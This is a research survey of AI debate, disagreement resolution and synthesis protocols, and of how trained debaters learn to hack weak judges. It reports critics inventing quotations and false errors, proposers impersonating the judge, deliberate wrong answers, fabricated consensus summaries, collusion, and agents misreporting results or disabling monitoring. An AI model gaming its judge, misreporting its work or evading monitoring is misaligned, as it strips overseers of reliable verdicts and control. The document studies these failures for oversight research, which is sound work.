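Jiang and colleagues name four things an agent can do in a turn. An agent with the right answer can keep it (persistence) or abandon it (overthinking). An agent with the wrong answer can adopt the right one (recovery) or keep its own (stubbornness). The exchange can end with both agents holding the right answer (truth consensus), both holding the wrong one (an agreement trap), or the two still disagreeing after five turns (disagreement collapse).

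One question was about a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. It asked which of five numbers is a step towards the solution. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which equals 24 but leaves out a 7.

After the agents read each other's reasons, GPT-4o switched to defending 3/7 and Claude to defending 6. In the second turn, GPT-4o went back to 6 and Claude to 3/7. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again and Claude kept the same answer, this time pointing out the unused 7.

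The disagreement depended on whether a solution had to use all four numbers. The puzzle's rules settled this from the start, but neither agent listed it as a conflict until the third turn. The exchange also nearly failed. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn while Claude gave up the right one, the two would have agreed on 6 and stopped.

### Better than debate, but not than the better agent

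The experiment used 620 expert-level exam questions on which exactly one of the two agents was right at the start. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each agent had to defend its first answer throughout. The "separate advisers" in the table did not read each other's arguments, which Arnesen and colleagues call double consultancy.

| Agents | Judge alone | More accurate agent alone | Separate advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
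|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

One of the two agents was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. With debate, the judges scored about the same. Most of their improvement over 19.6% came from having their attention drawn to the two answers, and the debate seems to have hardly helped them decide which one to believe.

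Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. But a judge would have scored higher, at 64.6%, by always taking the first answer from the more accurate agent in each pair, Claude or Kimi. A supervisor may not know which agent is better, but could find out by testing both on a few dozen questions with known answers. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, resolution also did worse than two separate advisers. Only the GLM-4.6 and Kimi pair did better than its stronger agent alone.

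Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which they dropped questions until each agent was right about half the time, so that always trusting the same agent would gain nothing. Resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%, averaged over the twelve combinations of agents, judges and question sets. Resolution's score is the best evidence that the exchange itself helps, and it is about nine points higher than picking an agent at random would give. Debate's score below 50% means that the wrong side was more persuasive or that judges chose answers neither agent had given.

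The agents agreed in at least 96% of exchanges, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy figures imply that more than 200 of those agreements were wrong, so the judge overruled at most two wrong agreements. Jiang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the result hardly depends on the judge's ability, since a weak judge then does as well as a strong one, but it also means that the judge did almost nothing as a safeguard.

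Judges that could follow a debate did better with debate than with resolution. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge for the first pair of agents, resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each question set, while debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

The filter on questions also makes reconciliation look better than it is. The experiment left out cases where two agents disagree and both are wrong, which a supervisor without an answer key could not do. Under these rules, such agents could only keep their own wrong answer or adopt the other's. If they agreed, the judge would almost certainly accept the wrong answer.

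### Who gave way, and when

Reconciliation favours the truth only if agents give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues published how often each agent made each of the four moves, which gives these rates per turn.

| Agent | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

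GPT-4o adopted the other agent's answer almost every time, whether or not its own was right. Claude's switching depended only slightly more on whether its own answer was right. If the two switched independently, they would have traded answers, as they did in the puzzle, in about 40% of turns. Kimi was the only agent much more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one, and its pair was the one that gained from the exchange.

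GPT-4o's behaviour can't be the conformity to a majority seen in larger groups, because with only two agents neither is outnumbered. It looks more like a general readiness to defer. Listing conflicts and naming a winner for each did not prevent this, since GPT-4o could name the other agent. Because of this behaviour, the experiment also provides little evidence about cruxes. Only 12 exchanges ended in disagreement, so the judge hardly ever had an isolated point of dispute to examine.

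### Honest, calibrated agents

Jiang and colleagues also prove that, when the judge is weak enough, disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate, provided that the agents are honest and well calibrated. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. The proof measures calibration with the Brier score, here

β = average of (p − z)²

where p is the agent's confidence in its answer, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is wrong but at least 50% confident adds at least 1/4 to this average, so it can be wrong at most 4β of the time. The chance that both agents are right is then at least

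1 − 8β

The proof assumes that a judge with no ability guesses between the two sides of a debate and is right half the time. Resolution is therefore certain to win if β is below 1/16 and the judge accepts what the agents agree on.

The published proof mistakenly defines p as the probability that the agent gives to the correct answer. Under that definition, an agent that was certain of a wrong answer would get a perfect score of 0. The argument works if p is instead the agent's confidence in its own answer, which is what the experiment recorded.

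Even so, the theorem doesn't explain the experiment. The researchers converted high, medium and low confidence to 75%, 50% and 25%, so an agent that was always right and always highly confident would still score 1/16. The bound could therefore never guarantee anything better than a coin toss. The agents' actual scores, averaged over all their moves, were between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as if they had always said 50%. GLM-4.6, for instance, reported high confidence nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong.

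Supporters of debate would also reject the theorem's assumption that the judge learns nothing from debate, which was bound to favour the alternative. In the dispute over a company's payments, debate was useful because it ended at a single payment that the judge could look up.

The assumption of honesty matters more in practice. A dishonest agent seems more dangerous in disagreement resolution than in debate, although Jiang and colleagues write that it would be about equally dangerous in both. An honest opponent in a debate keeps objecting until the end, whereas a dishonest agent in disagreement resolution only has to keep its answer until its partner gives way. GPT-4o gave way in 86% of the turns it began with the right answer.

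The researchers tried making one agent more eager to win agreement, more resistant to it, or more persuasive. On 126 questions, the number of right verdicts stayed between 84 and 90, compared with 85 without any change. But these agents still chose their own answers, so none was defending an answer it believed to be false.

### Reporting an agreement that nobody reached

Agents in a dispute control what they accept, but a third agent that writes the synthesis can misreport what they accepted. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses "fabricated consensus" to mean a fluent summary of an agreement that the record of the debate doesn't support.

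They simulated a crisis committee that had to divide a fixed budget while receiving conflicting information. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up the committee's recommendation, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each sentence against the debate and the documents the agents had used. The score, which they call provenance fidelity, is

sentences that the record supports / all sentences

The first drafts scored 0.29 when the conflict was severe and 0.18 when it was mild, so most of their claims had no support. The writer's instructions pushed it towards consensus and gave it no way to report a lack of consensus. The experiment therefore shows that such pressure can produce unsupported claims, but it does not measure how often they appear in ordinary summaries.

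Masłowski and Chudziak's remedy is the Active Provenance Gate, which publishes a synthesis only if its score is at least 0.95. Otherwise the writer gets a list of the sentences that lack support and has to redraft. After three failed attempts, the gate issues a "divergence report", which lists the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources. Redrafting raised the average scores to 0.62 and 0.59, but 75% of the severe conflicts and 60% of the mild ones still ended in a divergence report.

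That 60% is a problem because, with a threshold of 0.95, one unsupported sentence blocks any summary shorter than 20 sentences. Many of the reports about mild conflicts probably reflect careless writing or a strict checker rather than a real deadlock among the agents, and a reader who receives a divergence report can't easily tell which.

The choice of checker made a large difference. When Gemini 3 Flash checked drafts written by the same model, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. The stronger checker did better but still rejected only 63.3% of the drafts that tried to reconcile incompatible positions. Both figures rely on an AI model's judgement of what counts as support, which nobody compared with human judgements.

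Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical fields, the raw debates with both versions of the synthesis. Two thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. But in a scenario where the committee was deadlocked, 75.8% recognised the gate's output as more faithful to the evidence, and they rated their trust in it at 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary. In a scenario with more room for agreement, trust in the two was about the same. These readers could check both versions against the debate, whereas an official who read only the ordinary summary would see that it was fluent but couldn't tell what was missing.

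The gate can't catch omissions. It checks whether each sentence has support, so a synthesis that never mentions agent B's objection can get a perfect score. It also compares the synthesis with the debate, not the world, so a falsehood the agents asserted during the debate will pass. Combining the gate with a rule like Mashayekhi's, which requires a decision to record what happened to each blocking objection, would address some of the omissions.

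A synthesis can also fail by drawing the wrong conclusion from a good exchange. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one agent builds a case, another audits it, and a "Synthesizer" reads both and gives the final answer. They suggest that when the arguments are rated highly but the answer is wrong, the Synthesizer has probably failed to integrate the debate. This proposed category is useful, but they haven't counted the cases that fall into it. The Synthesizer may also have faithfully followed arguments that were persuasive and highly rated but wrong.

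Their results so far come from essay scoring. They compare each agent's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words, with another model's rating of its reasoning. The correlation between the two averaged 0.34 for the agent that built the case and 0.18 for the auditing agent. If that holds elsewhere, a Synthesizer would be wrong to ignore an objection because the critic had low confidence.

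### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while disagreeing about why it is right. In an example from *The Consistency Illusion*, three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says it stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, another says it blocks a receptor that slows the heart down, and the third says it stops an enzyme from breaking down a chemical messenger. The second explanation is correct. A synthesis that reported only the shared answer would hide the other two agents' mistakes, which could matter if someone asked what else the patient could safely take.

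The researchers split each agent's reasoning into steps and matched each step to the closest one from every other agent that gave the same answer. They then measured how similar the matched steps were and how many contradicted each other. On two sets of about 500 medical questions, one round of ordinary debate cut contradictions from 10.4% to 3.5% of steps on the first set and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the second. Similarity also fell, from 0.80 to 0.79 on the first set and from 0.80 to 0.77 on the second. The agents seemed to have dropped contradictory steps without replacing them with shared ones.

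The fall in contradictions may not be real, because the measurement excluded the questions that no longer had a majority answer after the debate. These made up about 15% of the total and were probably the hard ones. If every such question counted as wholly contradictory, the rates would be 18.2% and 18.8%, both higher than for agents that never spoke to one another. The fall in similarity is better supported, though it was very small on one of the two question sets.

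The remedy is the claim-ground-stance protocol described earlier, which also makes agents back each of their own claims with a named medical fact. It raised similarity to 0.91 on both sets but didn't raise accuracy, which was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary debate for one model on both sets and 6 points lower for another. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. So agents can reason much more alike without answering correctly more often.

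It isn't clear that agents should reason alike. The paper counts "complementary reasoning", where agents reach the right answer by different but compatible routes, as a severe failure, and reports that the protocol eliminated it. But two independent arguments for a conclusion are usually better evidence than the same argument twice. A supervisor should worry about incompatible reasons instead. Among the 50 right answers with the least aligned reasoning, cases of agents citing conflicting facts rose from 2 to 12 on one question set and from 1 to 15 on the other. The researchers think the stricter format exposed conflicts that vague wording had hidden. If so, the protocol did something more valuable than making reasoning more similar, because someone could look up the facts on which the agents disagree.

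### Accepting a proposal and refusing it

Cooper and Velásquez tested synthesis on ethical dilemmas, which have no answer key. Three agents running on the same model spoke for the person who must decide, the person most affected, and a third party. They stated their positions, rebutted one another and restated their positions. A moderator, also an AI model, then wrote a synthesis, which each agent could accept, accept with changes or reject. The moderator wrote a second proposal to meet the requested changes, and the agents voted yes or no on it.

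When the agents only debated and chose from a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in 6% of debates. Letting them propose their own actions raised this to 9%. No agent rejected the moderator's first synthesis, but the three never fully agreed on it because each wanted a different change. All three accepted the second proposal in 78 of 82 debates (95%).

Part of that jump comes from how the debates were counted and how the final vote was set up. The 95% excludes 18 of the 100 planned debates, which never produced a synthesis. The final vote also removed the option "accept with changes", which had prevented full agreement until then. The second proposals did address nearly all the requested changes, so the agents had some reason to accept them. But agreement among three copies of one model is weak evidence of what the people they represent would accept. Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge that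 such convergence "is not stakeholder consent".

Only 4 of the 246 votes went against the proposal, but these refusals may be more useful than the acceptances. They came from the agent playing a senior colleague in a case about a whistleblower at a drug company, and from the agent speaking for future pedestrians in a case about an engineer of self-driving cars. In both cases, meeting one party's request had directly harmed another's interests. Cooper and Velásquez suggest passing such refusals to a human. This is roughly what a good synthesis should provide on a question of value: a workable proposal and the identity of whoever it would hurt.

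The best-known system for finding common ground works with people instead of agents. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It collects people's opinions on a political question, drafts a group statement, and revises the draft after they criticise it. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only exchanging opinions. The statements also gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of only restating the majority's.

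However, Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval. That is a sensible aim for a question like whether to close a street, but on a factual question it could easily reward a false statement if most of the group were mistaken.

Research on human groups gives some reason to have groups argue before they agree. In 1986, the management researcher David Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that sought consensus with groups that had to go through a structured conflict first. Some of the conflict groups used devil's advocacy, in which part of the group attacks a plan. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, although people in the consensus groups were more satisfied. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual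 capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either method produced better recommendations than their average member, and that consensus groups did not. In the business-game experiments of *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry also led to better long-term planning than consensus, and this time participants were more satisfied with it than with the other methods.

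Jiang and colleagues' cooperative agents beat their adversarial ones, which doesn't necessarily contradict these results. The human groups argued and then had to agree on a plan, while the AI debaters could never concede anything. Disagreement resolution also starts from a real conflict, since the agents commit to different answers before either sees the other's. Both sets of results are compatible with letting agents disagree openly first and reconcile afterwards. However, forcing agents to agree lowered the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges.

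## What changes when agents are trained to win the argument?

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts rewards them both for being right and for fooling the judge. In the most encouraging experiment so far, published in August 2026, training a critic alongside the answering model kept a weak judge reliable and the answers accurate. The researchers had to keep the critic's messages short because, in early runs without a limit, the critic won by exploiting the judge and the answers got worse.

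Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is set, without doing the intended task any better. A coding agent does this if it edits the tests its program has to pass. Judge hacking is reward hacking where the reward is a judge's verdict.

A prompted model argues the way its earlier training taught it to. If that training made it polite and quick to admit mistakes, it will probably debate that way too. Training on verdicts makes winning messages more common, whatever made them win. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 often conceded at first that a solution was right. By the end of training they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

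### Debating hidden stories

In an early attempt from 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael had a model debate itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. They trained it with a version of Direct Preference Optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. An AI judge supplied the preferences.

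The researchers first had to train a better judge. In an earlier experiment, the AI judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. With the new judge, debate was the only format in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts. The gain was about 4%, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

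Each debater had to defend a wrong answer about half the time, so the experiment could show that training improved the judge's verdicts, but not that it would improve a model's own answers.

### One verdict, two rewards

Kenton and colleagues tested whether it would. In their set-up, one model plays both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, and a judge votes on whether the final answer is right. A proposer that wins a share r of the votes gets a reward of r, and the critic gets 1 − r. Training never changes the judge. The model can reason before it writes, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

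The problems resemble those in the AIME, a difficult American high school math competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that score but soon exceeded it.

The researchers compared debate with the same kind of training without a critic. They also trained with rewards for matching an answer key, which gives a rough ceiling for the other methods. In some runs the proposer could answer the critic before the judge voted.

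After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They count the debate as working if the proposer learns to give better answers, even if some of the critic's objections are false.

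They tracked the proposer's accuracy, its reward, and how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. For the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

Here A is the number of right answers the judge accepts, B the wrong answers it accepts, C the right answers it rejects and D the wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The proposer's reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Suppose the proposer then learns to sound more certain without getting better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.20.

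### A small gain and a steady judge

At its best point in training, the proposer answered 74.7% of the test problems correctly with debate and 72.6% without a critic. With the answer key it reached 77.3%. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks because the whole gap is under five points and the figure for the answer key comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without a critic. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

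What happened after the peak matters more than the two points. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Only someone with an answer key could have found the peak and stopped there. A developer training a model to write research plans has no such key and would see only the rising reward, which looks like progress. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there for many more steps, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

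Some of this steadiness could come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Both changes might delay judge hacking even if the critic's messages were useless.

The transcripts do show a difference in what the models learned. Without a critic, the proposer started adding comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

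Judge hacking also carried over well to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did much better on practised problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's votes. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a few training problems on which hacking is rewarded could be enough to teach the model to hack everywhere.

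Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline.

### The critic's word limit

In early runs with no length limit, the critic's messages grew until it won on almost every problem. It had learned to exploit the judge's preference for long messages. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and training became stable. They think training with debate probably leads to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the players.

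Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It pointed out real gaps in the proposer's reasoning but also raised quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its message to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any criticism.

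A critic may also need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and subtle errors are the ones a weak judge most needs help with. The right limit depends on the judge and the task. Here the researchers could use an answer key to see whether training had gone wrong, but they couldn't do that on the tasks debate is meant for.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was limiting the critic's progress. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train critics while keeping the proposer fixed. One critic was trained to classify each solution as right or wrong, and learned to do this reasonably well. Another was trained to lead the judge to the right verdict, and improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. In either case, the model had information about the solutions that it couldn't get the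 judge to accept.

The mathematics task may have understated what debate can do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, but a solution can contain an error and still end with the right number. Even after a critic found a real error, the judge might still have had to solve the problem alone. In the theory of debate, the judge only has to check one disputed step.

### A weaker judge, and debaters told to mislead it

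Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate would still help a judge that could barely follow the mathematics. They stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, training without a critic led to very fast hacking. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply to the critic, which had made no difference with the normal judge, slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic alone.

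This is encouraging for longer debates, although neither agent had learned to argue well. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge still seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it saw both sides.

The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win the judge's votes, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This also happened without a critic, so it shows the strength of the reward more than any special benefit of debate.

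When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors despite training. The judge accepted many of them, and its verdicts got worse. The proposer's answers improved about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct than one following an instruction.

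### Better answers from a fooled judge

A separate team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, became less reliable as training went on. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it was correct. In the two-round version, the critic first said a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the last message, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers. A stronger judge developed the same problem more slowly.

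The proposer's answers still improved, and more than they did without a critic, because training compared several answers to the same problem. If a judge gives a right answer a 10% chance and a wrong one a 5% chance, the right answer still scores higher and the model learns from the difference. The improvement would stop if the judge rejected right and wrong answers equally, because there would be no difference to learn from.

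Kenton and colleagues think the two results differ mainly because the teams used different models and problems. The other team's model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, which came from an easier collection called MATH. It was also already good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had less to learn as a critic. To leave room for improvement, that team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens.

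The length of the critic's public messages may matter more. In the separate experiment they could run to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, while Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind limited them to 150 words. In the Google DeepMind team's early runs without a limit, the critic also ended up dominating the judge. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in their main debate format, where the judge stayed reliable. Easy problems could have made things worse, since a critic with few real errors to find can win more often only by attacking correct answers. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so none of these explanations is established.

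### Does the critic need training too?

The 2018 argument for debate relies on an opponent that gets better at exposing mistakes as the other side gets better at hiding them. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether the critic's improvement adds anything. It imitated training by generating many answers and picking the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500.

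The researchers could then apply pressure to the proposer or the critic separately. If they draw n solutions at random from a pool of N and keep the one the judge likes most, the chance that they keep the solution with rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

where rank N is the judge's favourite. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the favourite has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a single draw. A larger n imitates more training.

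Selecting the solutions the judge preferred, with no critic, raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, where the judge increasingly preferred wrong programs. Adding an ordinary prompted critic improved accuracy overall and reduced this judge hacking. Adding a reply from the proposer helped further on programs and puzzles but made results worse on formal mathematical proofs. On programs and puzzles, debate also worked better than giving the proposer more thinking tokens.

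Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions. An ordinary critic did about as well as one under heavy pressure to win. This conflicts with the preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, in which critics that didn't train alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse.

Both results could be right. A proposer in a long training run can learn what a fixed critic overlooks and use that on every problem. Picking the best of ten solutions doesn't allow this, because nothing learned on one question carries over to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method might miss hacking strategies that work on all questions. Its main results also cover only 28 questions, which is too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

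### How fast a judge gives way

If hacking is the default, developers will want to know how long they can train against a particular judge before agents learn to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Their experiment with the weakened judge can't show whether the gap in ability causes this, because weakening a judge both widens the gap and makes the judge worse at judging.

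Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training two small Qwen2.5 models against several judges on school mathematics problems. There was no critic. One measure of the judge's ability was its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. A guessing judge has an AUC of 0.5. Wang also calculated how far training had fooled the judge:

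fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share at the start. A judge that went from accepting 26.5% of wrong answers to accepting 86% would be about 81% fooled.

These results are for the smaller of the two models, which has half a billion parameters. The last column gives the number of training steps until the judge was 30% fooled.

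| Judge | AUC at start | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 | Answers that are right, start → step 150 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 |
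| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 |

Under the worst judge, only 2% of the model's answers were right by the end of training, yet the judge accepted nearly all of its answers. No judge clearly improved either model. Training with the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the answer key, but training with the key didn't cause the large drops in accuracy that the weaker judges did.

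A simple arithmetic error can fool a judge. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted this with a score of 0.82. A critic would only have had to point to the last sum to expose the error.

Wang compared two pairs of models to test whether a judge's lead over the other model determines how quickly the judge is fooled. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7B judge had over the larger one, yet it was 30% fooled after about 17 steps, compared with about 45 for the 7B judge. The judge's own ability seems to have mattered more than its lead, and judges with a higher AUC also ended up less deeply fooled.

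This is weak evidence about supervising models that are more capable than their judge, because nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the model in training. In the one pair with a smaller judge, Wang found no sign that the gap mattered, but that judge came from a different model family. Twelve pairs are also too few to formally separate the two explanations. Size alone is a poor guide, since the same model ended up fooling three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters at rates between 37% and 85%. Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict which judges would hold up, but the results were inconclusive.

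### More than one judge

A better judge still makes mistakes, and a trained debater may find them. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy.

Suppose a debater can steer an argument so that it ends on any of 1,000 questions, and a judge would get 1% of them wrong. A dishonest debater can then win on ten questions. If three jurors each get 1% wrong independently of one another, a majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of questions, and the chance that the debater could win on even one of the 1,000 falls to about one in four. But if all three jurors get the same ten questions wrong, the jury protects no better than one judge.

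Shared mistakes can make a jury less accurate than its members. If each juror has a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. Training would probably push debaters towards questions that most jurors are likely to get wrong, since they can no longer win by exploiting a mistake that only one juror makes.

A useful jury therefore needs jurors with different weaknesses, and using different AI models doesn't guarantee that. In tests of judge panels by Carro and colleagues, discussion helped only the mixed panels, which fits this account. But the debaters had fixed statements to defend, so they couldn't look for the claims the panel was worst at judging. Carro and colleagues note that their tests measure average performance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. The worst case is the relevant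 one for a trained debater, because training searches for it. A better test would train a proposer and critic against a mixed jury and check whether the jury's verdicts stay accurate.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would require if developers relied on debate. Besides an accurate judge, debate would need exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input, according to UK AISI's summary of the sketch. These are meant to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. Continued training during use is meant to keep the system behaving that way, well enough for low-stakes settings.

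Exploration matters because training can only reward what a model tries. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it still gave some right ones, and the reward made those more common. If a model deliberately never showed its best work, training could not reinforce it, and the developers might conclude that the model had reached its limit.

An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither side can find, so it would defeat even a judge who evaluates individual steps perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed the prover-estimator protocol as one solution, but its guarantees assume that each side can respond to the other almost as well as possible. At least one team that trained language models on this protocol found that such assumptions systematically failed.

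Training also has to stabilise, and there is fairly good evidence that it does. A critic might lose the ability to expose an old trick once the proposer stops using it. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by pitting proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides improved at first and then stabilised, with no clear sign of cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test wouldn't reveal a skill that faded over a longer period.

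Debate also works only if both agents keep trying to win. Two agents that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge while appearing to debate normally. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and using debate to keep them that way during further training. They worry most that a model rewarded for small cheats, such as editing its own tests, will become willing to cheat in general. Under their proposal, people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and change the rules when something goes wrong, instead of judging individual answers.

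The remaining requirement is low stakes. Suppose an AI agent runs thousands of experiments for a company and misreports one. If a later debate exposes the false result, the company can repeat the experiment and train the agent not to do it again. But if the agent's first serious misstep is to disable the monitoring or leak the company's models, training it afterwards comes too late.
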